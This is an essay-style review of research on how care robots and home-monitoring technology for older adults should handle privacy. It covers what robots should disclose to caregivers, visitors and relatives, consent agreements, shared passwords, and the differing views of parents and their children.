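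Jenkins and Draper conclude that caregivers' interests should sometimes take precedence over the older person's. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, are stricter, and generally put the burden of proof on caregivers who want to know about someone's life or veto their decisions. They say the conflict between autonomy and heavy dependence does not arise for the project's intended user, who is only moderately disabled. But Louis fits that description fairly well and still relies on his daughters-in-law for food and laundry. His last bad fall took up days of their time.

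### Nurse's assistant or companion

People often judge what someone may pass on by that person's role. A nurse may tell the doctor about a patient's symptoms, but a friend would normally keep them private. The scenarios gave the robot no role, so participants variously treated it as a servant, a health worker, an extension of a health worker, a companion or just a machine. One older participant objected to the robot offering Louis poker because it was like a nurse coming in and saying, "Shall we have a game of poker?"

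Jenkins and Draper apply this reasoning to disclosure. If the robot is mainly an extension of the healthcare team, it may legitimately report that Marie is not walking. If it is a companion, its benefits may depend on her trusting it not to tell. Sorell and Draper compare a companion robot to the paid companions of late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century England, who lived with their employers and were something between a friend and a servant. Employers could confide in these companions, and servants were also expected to keep household matters private.

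In *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, Draper and Sorell (2014) acknowledge a weakness in the argument. Participants gave the robot whichever role supported the conclusion they wanted. They treated Louis's robot as a health worker when they wanted to stop him gambling, but treated the robot of another character, who was rude to it, as a servant or machine that had no business correcting her. The roles therefore show how people defend their judgements, but perhaps not how they reach them.

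Treating the robot as an extension of the nurse supports reporting to the care team, but it gives no general permission to inform the family. Nurses have duties of confidentiality, and a nurse who tells the doctor about Louis's blood pressure does not usually tell his daughters-in-law.

It is difficult for one robot to be both a companion and a monitor. Marie's robot keeps her company at the window, and could also count how often she refuses to go there. Louis uses the same robot for his evening poker and his medical readings. In a French group of informal caregivers, one participant argued that a caring robot should do what the person in its care asks, not what others ask. Another replied that it should also do what that person needs.

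Human caregivers often manage to be companions while also looking out for a client's safety. A home aide may chat with a client for an hour and still report a worrying bruise, and the client can ask her to keep the rest to herself. Jenkins and Draper would give a robot both roles too, but they put safety ahead of companionship, partly because in 2015 they found the evidence for the benefits of companion robots weak. To protect the companionship, they suggest letting the older person be present when a caregiver looks at the robot's information.

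Draper and colleagues suggest that developers might instead have to build several simpler robots, each with one clearly defined role. Marie would then know which robot reported to the nurse. But this would put more equipment in her home, and Draper and Sorell note that simpler devices may lose the "presence" that makes a person feel less alone. Separating the roles would also achieve little if the robots shared their data.

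One robot could perhaps be both a companion and an assistant if its user knew in advance who would receive each kind of information. It might, for example, send the nurse a count of Marie's walks but keep her conversations private. The household would need to set a rule for each kind of information, because calling the robot a "companion" or an "assistant" would not establish what it should report.

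### When safety outweighs a refusal

Sorell and Draper give autonomy priority among their six values. They say that by default a robot should not report on its user to outsiders without permission. If a pipe leaks, the robot or the house may cut off the water and then ask the user what to do, but it should not ask someone outside unless the user is incapacitated. They argue that an older person who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walker should be as free to make that choice as a middle-aged person.

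They make an exception for serious harm and accept that a robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the person's wishes. The threshold for reporting depends on the person's age and condition, since a fall that is minor at 45 may not be at 90. But they want the threshold to stay quite high, because an overcautious robot could leave an older person with few decisions to make for themselves.

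The focus groups mostly agreed that autonomy came first. "If they say no it should be no," one older French participant said. But they gave safety more weight than Draper and Sorell had expected, which led the two researchers to conclude that it might matter more than they had thought. Jenkins and Draper add that overriding a person's choice now can protect their autonomy later, because a bad injury may leave them dependent on others.

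That is a good reason to worry about Louis, but he has already spent hours on the floor and still prefers to manage alone. Sorell and Draper suggest that competent users might be allowed to decide what counts as an emergency. A delay before the alarm lets Louis manage alone only if he can still get up. If he can't, participants would let the robot overrule him.

### Agreeing the rules before the robot arrives

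Some participants avoided the conflict by assuming that the older person had accepted the rules beforehand. "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house," said an older Dutch participant, who thought Marie therefore had to accept what it did. Sorell and Draper had independently suggested something similar.

In Draper and Sorell's proposal, the provider (such as a health authority or local council) would explain what the robot can do and how to refuse or stop cooperating, and would ask which functions the person wants. The person might try living with the robot for a while, and then without it. Their agreement would cover what the robot keeps and what it sends to the provider, formal caregivers and relatives. The person could normally veto sharing with any of these groups, or with particular people in them.

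Louis, for instance, could let his doctor see his blood pressure without letting his daughters-in-law see it. The agreement might also let him pause the monitoring briefly, perhaps for a private conversation. If someone kept ignoring the robot's help, the provider could arrange an interview about removing it, and the person could see and discuss the evidence first. Jenkins and Draper also suggest reviewing the decisions about information periodically.

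A person's agreement to have a robot counts only to the extent that they chose it freely. One older participant in Hertfordshire said that Marie should pay some attention to the robot because she had presumably chosen it freely, without being told that she would otherwise "have got to go to care". But an informal caregiver in another Hertfordshire group suggested having people sign that they accepted a robot instead of going into a care home, which is very close to the pressure the older participant assumed Marie had not faced.

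Draper and colleagues argue that a provider may take back a robot if its user will not cooperate with its therapeutic purpose, even if the user loses other functions they value. They say this does not amount to coercion if the goals were reasonable and the user understood them in advance. The argument is less convincing when applied to disclosure, because Marie might let the robot report on her walking only to avoid losing the reminders about her antibiotics.

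Even an agreement made freely and carefully would leave gaps. Louis discovered the poker sites after the robot had arrived, so the agreement might not have covered who could learn about them. Draper and Sorell mention other things a caregiver may come across, such as an unexpected person in the householder's bed, a call to a betting office or a solicitor's letter about a will. If the family asks about these, a human caregiver has to weigh a promise of confidentiality against other duties. Draper and Sorell say that for a robot "there is no such tension", because it does not judge what it records. But someone has to decide how the robot will answer, and that person faces the same difficulty without knowing the details of the case.

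Patients' health also changes. A ten-minute delay that suits Louis this year may be too long next year, and a person who signs the agreement while cognitively able may later lose the capacity to reconsider it. Draper and Sorell say the agreement could include a threshold for emergencies, but they don't propose one.

### The robot as a witness to caregivers

A robot that records Marie's care also records the people who provide it. A Dutch formal caregiver disliked the idea of a device in the home that could be "programmed at all times to turn against me". Other formal caregivers feared that monitoring would interfere with their work, but did not explain how.

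Draper and Sorell think that paid workers cannot object on privacy grounds to monitoring of how they do their jobs, especially if they know about it in advance. Recordings might discourage poor care and settle disputes about what happened. Draper and Sorell cite a British survey in which 2.6% of people aged 66 and over in private households reported mistreatment during the past year by a relative, close friend or care worker. Because that figure includes mistreatment by relatives and friends, a robot that monitored only paid workers would miss some of it. Jenkins and Draper suggest that a robot could also monitor informal caregivers, for example to see whether they encourage someone to ignore medical advice.

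The older person has the strongest privacy claim here, since they may be undressed or talking about private matters during a visit. Draper and Sorell say that recording would almost certainly require that person's consent, unless someone suspected both poor care and intimidation. They suggest that access to the recordings might be limited to audits and cases of suspected misconduct.

Paid workers are owed more than advance notice. Some in the groups complained that they had too little time with clients, and that staying longer with one made them late for the next. A recording would show that a visit was rushed but not why. Draper and Sorell warn that monitoring may make workers hostile to the robot unless employers also use the information to improve working conditions. Fairness seems to require letting workers see a recording and respond to it before anyone acts on it, as Marie could with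 the evidence about her walking. Clients may also start to trust a caregiver less if they know the robot is checking that caregiver's work.

Letting an older person pause the robot's monitoring protects their privacy, but a caregiver who wanted to hide poor care could force them to pause it. Draper and Sorell reply that the older person might be no worse off than before they had a robot. That is true only if relatives and managers keep checking on them as often as before.

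## How much a robot should tell a visitor

A visitor often has no part in someone's care, but may be able to help with something if a robot mentions it. Dietrich, Krüger and Weisswange (2023), in *What should a robot disclose about me?*, asked 155 people online how much a robot should say in such cases. People most often chose a vague remark that left out the private detail. They chose it about twice as often as a full explanation and more than twice as often as silence.

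The three researchers worked for Honda's research institutes and were interested in robots as "mediators" that encourage people to spend time together or help each other. When a robot cannot do something for its owner, it may need to ask another person, and the request can reveal something about the owner.

### David's lost tablets

The people in the study first watched a two-minute animated video about David, an older man who lives alone, and Natsu, a robot he recently acquired. They then read short descriptions in which someone visits David and Natsu knows something about him that the visitor could act on.

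In one situation, David has been looking for his blood pressure medication. If Natsu tells the visitor, the visitor can help David look but also learns what he takes. Participants chose the most appropriate of four responses, which ranged from full disclosure to none. The table's wordings are illustrative and follow the researchers' definitions. The percentages cover all the situations in the study, not just this one.

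| Response | What Natsu might do | What the visitor learns from Natsu | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Says, "David was looking for his blood pressure tablets. Could you look for them together?" | David takes blood pressure medicine and has mislaid it | 21% |
| Abstracted | Says, "David was looking for something earlier. Could you look for it together?" | David has mislaid something | 44% |
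| Non-verbal | Shows a magnifying glass on its eye screens and looks around the room | Perhaps that something is missing | 18% |
| Silent | Does nothing | Nothing | 17% |

The abstracted response lets David decide what the visitor learns. He can say that he has lost his tablets or that it doesn't matter. Silence protects his privacy completely, but he may go without his medicine. The non-verbal response is only as discreet as the symbol, since a picture of a pill bottle would reveal nearly as much as the explicit sentence.

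Earlier work treated disclosure as a choice between telling and not telling. For example, *Confidant* (2022) describes a controller that uses features of a conversation to decide whether a robot may share it with another user. Dietrich and colleagues expected people to want intermediate options, and 45% of their participants used all four responses offered at least once, while about nine in ten used at least three. Offering four responses probably encouraged participants to vary their answers, but they could have used only the two extremes, and few did.

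The study's design also favoured disclosure. The video showed David pleased with his robot, and the responses that revealed more were generally more likely to get him help. Participants also could not choose to have Natsu ask David first, which some of those who picked the abstracted response might have preferred.

### Family, friends and near-strangers

Dietrich and colleagues wrote 16 base scenarios and varied whether the visitor was a family member, a friend or someone David hardly knew, such as a new neighbour. Two scenarios made no sense with a near-stranger, which left 46 descriptions. Each participant judged 15 or 16 of them.

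People accepted more disclosure to family than to anyone else. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether answers in some groups tend to rank higher than in others, showed a clear effect of relationship (χ² = 57.4 with 2 degrees of freedom, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, answers about family differed from those about friends and from those about near-strangers (p < .01 for both). Answers about friends and near-strangers did not detectably differ (p = .64).

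The visitor's identity mattered most when David had asked Natsu about a strange cough and when he had worn the same clothes for several days. It mattered little when Natsu mentioned back pain, a cinema visit or too much time watching television. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that participants saw an urgent need for a relative to hear about the cough, which might be a symptom of a serious illness. A daughter could take David to a doctor, whereas a new neighbour might not know what to do.

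The researchers conclude that a mediating robot must at least be able to tell family from other people. That is a sensible minimum, but the older people in the ACCOMPANY focus groups had mixed feelings about family access, which suggests that a robot should not treat every relative as entitled to know more.

### Why health was easier to mention than moods

After judging the situations, participants ranked health as the most sensitive kind of information, ahead of emotions, but they had let Natsu speak more openly about David's health than about his emotions or activities. Information type had a clear overall effect on their choices (χ² = 84.2 with 4 degrees of freedom, p < .01).

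| Information | Number of scenarios | Example of what Natsu mentions | Disclosure that participants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 2 | David was looking for his chessboard | Most |
| Health | 5 | David has run out of rheumatism ointment | Less |
| Activities | 2 | David has been sitting in front of the television a lot | Least |
| Negative emotions | 5 | David seemed sad after a phone call | Least |
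| Positive emotions | 2 | David was very happy this week | Least |

Dietrich and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the robot got the information. Natsu had learned about David's emotions and activities by observing him, but in some of the health scenarios, David himself had told Natsu, for example by complaining about his back. People may more readily accept a robot passing on what its owner told it than what it noticed by watching him. The researchers did not vary the source separately, so they could not test this explanation.

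Participants may also have accepted the more sensitive disclosure because it was more useful. A visitor who hears that David is out of ointment can buy some, but there is little to do with the news that he was happy this week except ask him about it, and David could have brought that up himself.

The activity scenarios were also unflattering. Telling a guest that David has not changed his clothes for days implies that he is neglecting himself. Few people would want a robot to point that out, even if they ranked "activities" low in a list of sensitive topics. Running out of ointment, however, is nobody's fault. The word "health" may have made participants think of a serious diagnosis, while the health scenarios mostly concerned ordinary complaints and errands.

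These explanations are hard to separate because each type had so few scenarios. Only two were about activities, so the result may depend on those particular stories. The statistical test also assumes that the answers are independent. The researchers say that randomising the questions ensured this, but a cautious person can still answer all 15 cautiously, whatever their order. The finding that health was easier to mention than moods is therefore too weak to support a rule that robots may talk freely about health, though it is a good reason to ask people about specific disclosures.

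### Cautious and relaxed participants

The researchers also grouped participants by how often they chose each response. They used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar people or groups, and stopped when the next merger would have joined much less similar groups. This left three clusters. The largest, the "concerned" cluster (41% of participants), generally preferred Natsu to reveal less. The "unconcerned" cluster (30%) was generally open to disclosure, and the remaining 29% fell in between.

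Very few people in the study chose silence in most situations, so the concerned participants did not simply want a silent robot. The concerned and unconcerned clusters tended to agree on which situations were more delicate, so a robot might start with a general level of caution for each owner and adjust it for particular topics. Men and women did not differ significantly in how often they chose any of the four responses.

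Nearly a third of participants added their own comments about when a robot should be careful. Six mentioned sex or romantic relationships and four mentioned money, neither of which appeared in the scenarios. One wanted disclosure always left to the owner. Another did not want the robot to correct "lies". If David tells a friend that he feels fine and the robot brings up his cough, it contradicts him in front of his guest, even if the comment was meant to help.

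### Young people judging an older man

David is an older man, but 64% of the people who judged his situation were between 18 and 29, 31% were between 30 and 49, and 5% were between 50 and 64. The researchers reported no participants over 64. Just over half of the participants lived in Portugal. The study therefore shows what mostly young, mostly southern European adults think suits an older man.

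Dietrich and colleagues found no sign that age affected the answers. But 5% of 155 is about eight people, too few to reveal a difference between the young and the middle-aged, let alone the old. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have identified with the visiting son or daughter instead of David. This could have produced the result about family, since a worried son or daughter has their own reasons for wanting to hear about a cough.

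People may also be more relaxed about someone else's privacy than they would be about their own. But the researchers cite earlier work in which people overestimated how much privacy they would later insist on. It's unclear which effect would be stronger for someone in David's position. The finding that people want something between full disclosure and silence seems likely to hold for older people too, but the percentages may differ.

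### Repeating one resident's words to another

Older people raised a different problem in four workshop discussions in Stockholm, reported in *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024). The 28 participants were Swedish speakers aged 66 to 86, and most lived with a partner. They watched a researcher talk to a robot for two minutes, then discussed everyday scenes such as a family visit or a card game with friends. They did not talk to the robot themselves before or during the discussions.

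One man imagined living in a retirement home, where a resident might ask a robot that had just been with Karin, "what did she say then?" Karin's neighbour could get information by asking, whereas David's visitors receive it only if Natsu decides to mention it. A woman in the same group said it would be very strange to tell the robot about your whole life if someone else could then access it. Another said that without protection against this, you would have to "censor yourself all the time". A companion robot would then be of little use to someone who wanted to talk about a quarrel or a fear.

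Participants in another group wanted the robot to sense who it was talking to. Younger people interviewed by Bell and colleagues had similar worries. Their main privacy concern about sharing a robot with other members of a household was confidentiality, and one person wondered what a roommate with bad intentions could find out.

To protect Karin, the robot would have to link her words to her when she says them, and later recognise that the person asking is someone else. If it did only the second, it could identify the neighbour but not which information came from Karin. Even accurate speaker recognition would not establish what Karin wanted. She may be glad for the neighbour to know that she has a cold but not want her son to know. One woman in the Stockholm workshops mentioned that people can have difficult relationships with their families, and wanted users to be able to delete what they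 had told the robot.

Recognition also reduces privacy, because the robot has to store a record of a person's voice or face to recognise them. That seems a lot to collect from a guest who comes once. A household could limit this by having the robot recognise only its owner and a few people the owner has chosen, and treat everyone else as a stranger. The vignette results give this some support, since participants treated friends much like near-strangers. A visitor would then hear less than the owner might have allowed, but the owner can usually tell them the rest.

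### Being overheard

Even when a robot speaks to the right person, others nearby may overhear. Participants in the David study ranked location and the number of people present as the factors that influenced them least. But every scenario took place in David's home with one visitor, so they had no reason to think about either.

Location mattered more in a Swiss nursing home. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk with them to the therapy room. All the groups wanted the robot to make personal conversation on the way without revealing anything sensitive.

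Residents seemed willing to let the robot know about their hobbies and former jobs. Some caregivers thought that talk about residents' families was a problem. One said that family and health shouldn't be discussed in the hallway, which should be a public setting "where only trivial topics are talked about". All three relatives disliked the idea of the robot having any information about the family. One of them feared that remarks about relatives could cause offence. If a robot mentions a resident's divorced daughter, the daughter, who may never have met the robot, also loses some privacy.

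One of the bystanders thought the robot should learn about people through conversation, not from information someone else had entered. "I am prepared to disclose what I tell," this person said. That fits Dietrich and colleagues' explanation for the health result, although a single remark is weak evidence. A resident expected the robot to keep anything it was told confidential. Caregivers generally agreed, but made an exception for information about a resident's physical or psychological condition. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should ask the resident before passing this on.

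They also propose that the robot stick to current events, raise personal topics only if the resident does, and change the subject if the conversation turns to something sensitive such as family. This would protect relatives, but a woman who wants to talk about her daughter may be hurt when the robot changes the subject. The robot could instead suggest continuing the conversation in her room, where passers-by wouldn't hear it. The relatives might still object, since they were not only concerned about conversations in the hallway.

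Private conversation is difficult in a care home. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe shared spaces and staff who change from shift to shift, and note that older people often have impaired hearing or sight. A robot may have to speak loudly to be understood, which makes it easier to overhear. Text on a small screen avoids this problem, but some residents cannot read it.

In *For You, Not for Everyone*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026) tested a screen of this kind with 40 adults, whose average age was about 28. Each took a short Japanese lesson from a robot, and partway through, a stranger came in and sat about two metres away. The robot then made two rude remarks about the learner's work, including one that their pronunciation had "butchered" the language. Both remarks were scripted and did not depend on how well the learner had done.

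For half the learners, the robot said the remarks aloud. For the others, it looked around, detected the stranger, turned its body and screen away from them, said something brief to get the learner's attention and showed the remark silently. Learners who saw the remarks on screen rated the robot as more aware of privacy and more socially competent. The evidence that they felt less embarrassed was inconclusive, perhaps because the insult was the same either way.

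The robot changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether people valued the silence, the turning or the search for a bystander. Turning away also has a disadvantage in a home, because a friend who sees Natsu turn to show David a message will know that there is something to hide, even if they can't read it. The study does show that a robot can adapt to an audience with fairly little information. The robot didn't need to know who the stranger was. It stored 50 samples of the learner's face and posture to distinguish the learner from anyone else, processed the images locally and deleted the samples after the lesson.

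### Choosing when to speak

In the Stockholm workshops, participants wanted the robot to talk and ask questions when its owner was alone, but to keep out of the conversation when guests came. "When I have my friends at home, I think it should be quiet," one man said. He and others still wanted it to listen, so they could discuss the evening with it afterwards. One woman would let it speak during a card game if someone asked it to settle a factual disagreement.

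This arrangement protects the owner better than his friends. The robot says nothing about him in front of them, but it remembers what they said over cards and may discuss it with him the next day. They might speak differently if they knew this. The man who wanted a quiet robot imagined using these talks to vent about jealousy or to go over what someone had told him.

Waiting also gives the robot a chance to ask permission. In the online coaching study of 200 adults, a robot could share information from an activity tracker with a human coach. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* reports that 99 participants wanted the robot to ask them only before the session, while they were alone with it. 100 wanted it to ask both before and during the session, and one wanted it to ask only during the session. The study involved a coach rather than a casual visitor, and the information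 included signs of sexual activity, so people may be less strict about a robot mentioning a lost chessboard.

A pilot study hints that people prefer a robot to wait for a question before it shares personal information. *Users' Perception on Appropriateness of Robotic Coaching Assistant's Disclosure Behaviors* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2024) showed 22 people videos of an on-screen robot that either answered a coach's questions or volunteered the same information. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, remarks about the person's steps scored 4.36 when the coach had asked and 3.18 when the robot interrupted. The scores for heart rate were 3.36 and 2.36, and those for sleep were almost the same. Only 11 people watched each version and there were no significance tests, so the evidence is weak. A question from someone else also does not give the robot permission from the person concerned,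 as the Karin example shows.

A discreet robot must therefore choose how much to say and when, as well as whom to tell. If Natsu sees David searching for his tablets before his friend arrives, it can ask David whether it may mention them to the friend. Once the friend is in the room, asking "May I tell him about your blood pressure tablets?" would reveal that David takes them. Natsu could instead ask David whether he would like help finding what he was looking for. It could also wait until the friend has gone home, but by then David may have missed his dose.

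## What caregivers may see

Caregivers who can look in on someone through an app don't have to rely on a robot to report things. About a quarter of American caregivers now monitor someone remotely with apps, video or wearable devices, nearly double the share of five years ago, according to AARP figures in The Star's *How ‘age tech’ might help you grow old at home* (2026). In March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection non-profit, surveyed older adults and caregivers about such technology. Caregivers were more comfortable than older adults with all four products in the surveys, and the gap was widest for one that let relatives look in through a camera.

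### Four imagined products

*Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector* (Wrigley, 2026) reports on online surveys by the polling company YouGov of 1,000 Americans aged 55 and over and 1,005 caregivers, and describes both samples as nationally representative. YouGov screened 4,929 people to find the caregivers, and weighted both groups to match census figures for age, gender, race and education. But "caregiver" meant anyone who helps a person over 55 in their personal life, "such as by helping set up new technology", so the group could include both a woman who bathes her father every morning and a man who sets up his aunt's tablet. The older adults were 68 on average, so many of them probably needed no care, and some may have been caring for a parent.

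Each person read about two of the four products, assigned at random, so about 500 people in each group judged each product. They responded to eight statements, including "I would feel comfortable using this technology". Wrigley describes a six-point scale with a separate "unsure" option, but the published questionnaire shows five answers, with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. On either scale, people who did not say they were comfortable may have been undecided rather than opposed.

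AffectionConnection, the product with the camera, was software that used the cameras in people's own phones and smart televisions, not a robot. An AI companion called Alfie would chat, give reminders and answer calls automatically, and relatives could "look in" without disturbing the person. People might feel more uneasy about a robot that could carry its camera into the bedroom, or less uneasy, as some did with the mobile robot in the surprise party experiment.

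| Product | What a caregiver could see or receive | Older adults comfortable | Caregivers comfortable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectionConnection, an AI companion | A live view through a camera | 28.5% | 43.9% | 15.5 |
| Pocket Pal, a savings app | Prescriptions, refill alerts, appointments | 31.6% | 45.5% | 13.8 |
| Power Pill, a pill dispenser | Alerts about missed or late doses | 45.0% | 53.6% | 8.6 |
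| FinWisdom, a money manager | Alerts about unusual spending and missed bills | 30.8% | 37.7% | 6.9 |

The table only partly supports Wrigley's conclusion that caregivers and older adults differ most over monitoring features such as cameras. The gap between the two groups was almost as wide for Pocket Pal, which had no camera, as for AffectionConnection, and it was among the narrower ones for the dispenser that reported every missed dose. With about 500 people per group, chance could move each gap by around six points in either direction. To isolate the effect of the camera, the researchers would have had to describe the same companion with and without one.

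The comparison between products is more reliable because random assignment probably made the groups judging them similar. Older adults were clearly more comfortable with the pill dispenser than with the companion. This suggests that the woman who forgot her blood pressure tablet would accept an alert about it more easily than a view of her kitchen, although fewer than half the older adults were comfortable even with the dispenser.

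In the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Concerns Are A Top Barrier to AgeTech Adoption Among Older Adults* (2026), 50.9% of the older adults were unsure whether the products respected privacy. Their uncertainty was reasonable, since the descriptions did not explain who would store the information or for how long.

The comfort question also meant different things to the two groups. Caregivers rated their comfort with using each product "as a caregiver", so they were imagining watching someone, while the older adults were imagining being watched. The same person might well answer differently in each role.

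### Mothers and their children

The surveys sampled older adults and caregivers separately, so they cannot show how often a parent and child in the same family disagree. For *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) interviewed ten mothers and one adult child of each. The mothers lived alone, had several chronic conditions, were cognitively able and received meals from Meals on Wheels, a delivery service. The interviewer spoke to each person privately.

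Among ten mother-child pairs, six mothers and seven children were open to location tracking, now or in the future. Three mothers and six children were open to activity sensors in the home, and one mother and seven children were open to round-the-clock web cameras. Whenever a pair disagreed about a device, the child was in favour and the mother was against. Ten pairs are too few to estimate how common such disagreements are, but they show that the difference can occur within families, not just between separate samples.

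The children were also poor judges of what their mothers thought. One daughter said her mother was "very adaptable and cooperative" and wouldn't mind any of the devices, but the mother said sensors would feel like "the Gestapo checking on her". Three children were already considering a camera and said it would not affect privacy at all, while their mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy.

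Some of the mothers' reasons for wanting privacy would be hard to explain to a son or daughter. One wanted to be able to take forbidden food from the refrigerator. Many worried about romantic relationships. One said a woman might love another woman and have children who disliked it, and at the end of the interview she said that she was in love herself. A camera would threaten this privacy, and so could a door sensor that recorded a visitor arriving in the evening and leaving the next morning.

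All ten children thought their mothers would not understand the basic functions of the devices, but every mother could explain in her own words what each device collected, who would receive the information and how. Seven children felt it was not important for their mother to understand fully, and nine were confident they could persuade her to accept monitoring. A robot's maker therefore cannot rely on a son or daughter to report what a parent wants or to explain the robot to the parent.

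### Passwords and proxy consent

A caregiver who has someone's password can agree to things in that person's name. Wrigley reports that 65% of the surveyed caregivers held at least some of the older person's logins, and 20% held all of them, but 68.8% of the older adults said they shared no logins with helpers. Waldo, Wrigley and Montezemolo (2026), in *AgeTech*, report that only 22% of older adults remembered giving a helper personal information to set up a device or app. Wrigley calls the mismatch a "Password Paradox" and suggests that some older adults may keep up a "facade of password independence".

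These figures can both be true because they describe different people. Suppose 48 in every 100 people over 55 have one helper each, and 65% of those helpers hold a login. About 31 of the 100 people then share a login and 69 do not, which matches what both groups reported without anyone hiding anything. The questions also differed. Older adults said whether they "share" logins, while caregivers said whether they "know or keep" them. A daughter who creates an account for her father knows the password even if he never gave it to her.

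Wrigley writes that about 79% of older adults reject a caregiver consenting on their behalf, but the published questionnaire has no question about whether they would find this acceptable. The closest question is whether a helper has "ever" given consent for a company to collect their data. If the 79% are the people who answered no, they were describing what they believed had happened. Some of them might be happy to let a daughter deal with the terms and conditions. Others might not know that a helper has already consented for them, because a helper who taps "agree" while setting up a device may never mention it.

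Shared passwords make it easy for caregivers to consent against older people's wishes, although the surveys do not show that most caregivers do so. A company usually cannot tell whether the care recipient or someone else entered the password. Waldo and colleagues quote the terms of a real but unnamed product that lets someone become a caregiver on the account by completing the initial set-up. An existing caregiver can also add another. The account holder may be able to appoint an "Admin Caregiver", who can do anything the holder can, including ending the holder's access. The terms allow the older person to remove a caregiver at any time, but an Admin Caregiver could apparently lock the older person out first.

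A caregiver who consents on someone's behalf may not know what they have agreed to either. Alkhatib, Waycott and colleagues (2021), in *Caregivers’ Perspectives on Privacy in Aged Care Monitoring Devices*, interviewed 12 caregivers, most of whom had used such devices. Only two read or would read the privacy policy first. One of the others realised during the interview that they had "completely ignored" it. Consent from a caregiver who has not read the policy adds little protection, even if the older person was glad to leave the decision to them.

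Banning caregivers from helping with accounts would leave some people without a device they want. It would be better to give the helper a separate login. A son could then reconnect the robot to the internet without being able to give himself access to its camera. Waldo and colleagues similarly suggest giving older adults "easily reversible control" over what caregivers can see or agree to on their behalf.

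### When nobody asks to stop

Wrigley reports that for 74.6% of caregivers, the older person never asked to reverse monitoring once it was in place. Wrigley thinks this probably reflects a permanent loss of control over personal data rather than continued enthusiasm.

Caregivers answered a broader question, which was whether, to their knowledge, someone they support had ever wanted to take back consent for data sharing on a device or app. It did not mention monitoring. The questionnaire also shows no filter to exclude caregivers whose relative had never agreed to share any data, and these caregivers could truthfully answer no.

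Even people who live with monitoring may have different reasons for staying silent about it. Some may be satisfied, perhaps because a device once brought help after a fall. Others may be resigned to it. An article in Generations, the journal of the American Society on Aging, describes older adults in declining health who often felt that relatives had persuaded them to accept cameras or fall detectors to stay at home. If they believe the alternative is a care home, they have good reason not to complain.

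People may also stay silent because they don't know what the device shares, or that they could stop it. The caregiver might not have heard about an objection or recognised one. The daughter who called her mother "cooperative" would probably have reported that her mother had no wish to withdraw, whatever her mother thought of the sensors.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the older people themselves, preferably without the caregiver in the room. They could first ask what the device shares and how to turn sharing off, and then whether the person wants to turn it off. Households could ask the same questions from time to time. If an older person can answer the first two and is still happy to share the information, that is better evidence of consent than 74.6% of caregivers can provide.

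### Sharing by recipient

People distinguish between possible recipients of their information, although the American surveys treated "caregiver" as a single recipient. *In-Home Monitoring and Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults* (Choi, 2019) reports interviews with 170 people at senior centres in South Korea, whose average age was 77. They were more willing to share home-monitoring information with family and hospitals than with researchers, government agencies or insurance companies, and 13.5% did not want to share it with anyone.

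People who lived with others were much more willing to share than people who lived alone. The odds ratio was 20.5 for vital signs such as heart rate, 5.3 for medication and 4.5 for toileting. If half of the people living alone would share their vital signs, an odds ratio of 20.5 would mean that about 95% of those living with others would do so. An estimate this large from 170 people is probably imprecise, but the direction matters because developers often design home robots with people who live alone in mind, and they were the less willing group in this sample. Perhaps people who live with others have less to lose, since a husband already sees whether his wife takes her tablets.

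Younger participants and skilled internet users in Korea were also less willing to share. In the American surveys, by contrast, people who owned more devices were more open to the products, as were those in their late fifties. These results may not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Someone can enjoy a new device and still object to where it sends information, and experience with the internet may give them more reasons to object. The "younger" Koreans may also have been older than most of the Americans.

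In *Mobile and Connected Health Technology Needs for Older Adults Aging in Place*, older adults felt more comfortable sharing readings such as weight and blood pressure with health providers than with family or friends. The older people in the ACCOMPANY focus groups felt much the same.

People may trust one professional and not another. A patient in *Need for personalized monitoring of Parkinson’s disease* was happy for a physiotherapist to see the data because they met every two weeks, but said "maybe someone else not". Some patients in that study would exclude insurers, which may be hard to arrange if the insurer pays for the device. Berridge and Wetle note that in some American states Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, already covers the kinds of monitoring they studied.

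### What caregivers want to know

Many caregivers want less information than a robot could give them. One informal caregiver, whose mother lived alone, told Alkhatib and colleagues, "Emergencies! You don't want to know day-to-day activities." For this caregiver, one message a day was enough to know how the mother was getting on. Most of the 12 caregivers interviewed thought fall detection would be useful. Formal caregivers also preferred alarms for emergencies only, but their employers expected them to check the data regularly. One checked a monitor about every two hours.

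Relatives differ in how much they want to know. *User Requirements for Technology to Assist Aging in Place* describes a 29-year-old granddaughter who wanted to know about every medical appointment and its outcome, as well as her grandmother's diet and whereabouts. A 56-year-old daughter in another family wanted to hear only about hospital stays, her mother's condition after surgery and serious falls. Some of the older adults would let the device pass on anything, while others would let it pass on only serious matters.

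Living far away makes caregivers want more information, but it also limits what they can do with it. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, Tian, Dunn and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people in Europe who had no siblings and whose parents lived abroad, mostly in China. They valued alerts about falls and medical events. One explained that if they knew a parent's heart rate or blood pressure, they could phone a friend who lived near the parent and say what was wrong. Others thought they had a weaker claim to the data because they could not provide immediate help. One imagined a parent objecting, "You are my child, not my doctor."

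A couple of these participants would install devices against a parent's wishes if the parent's health were poor enough. One said that a parent with a clear mind would definitely object to a camera, but if it seemed necessary, "I would install it without them knowing." Many others rejected secret installation as disrespectful. Another participant would consider hiding sensors from a mother who showed signs of dementia, but would not want to watch her, whatever her condition, and asked, "Isn't it just a prison?"

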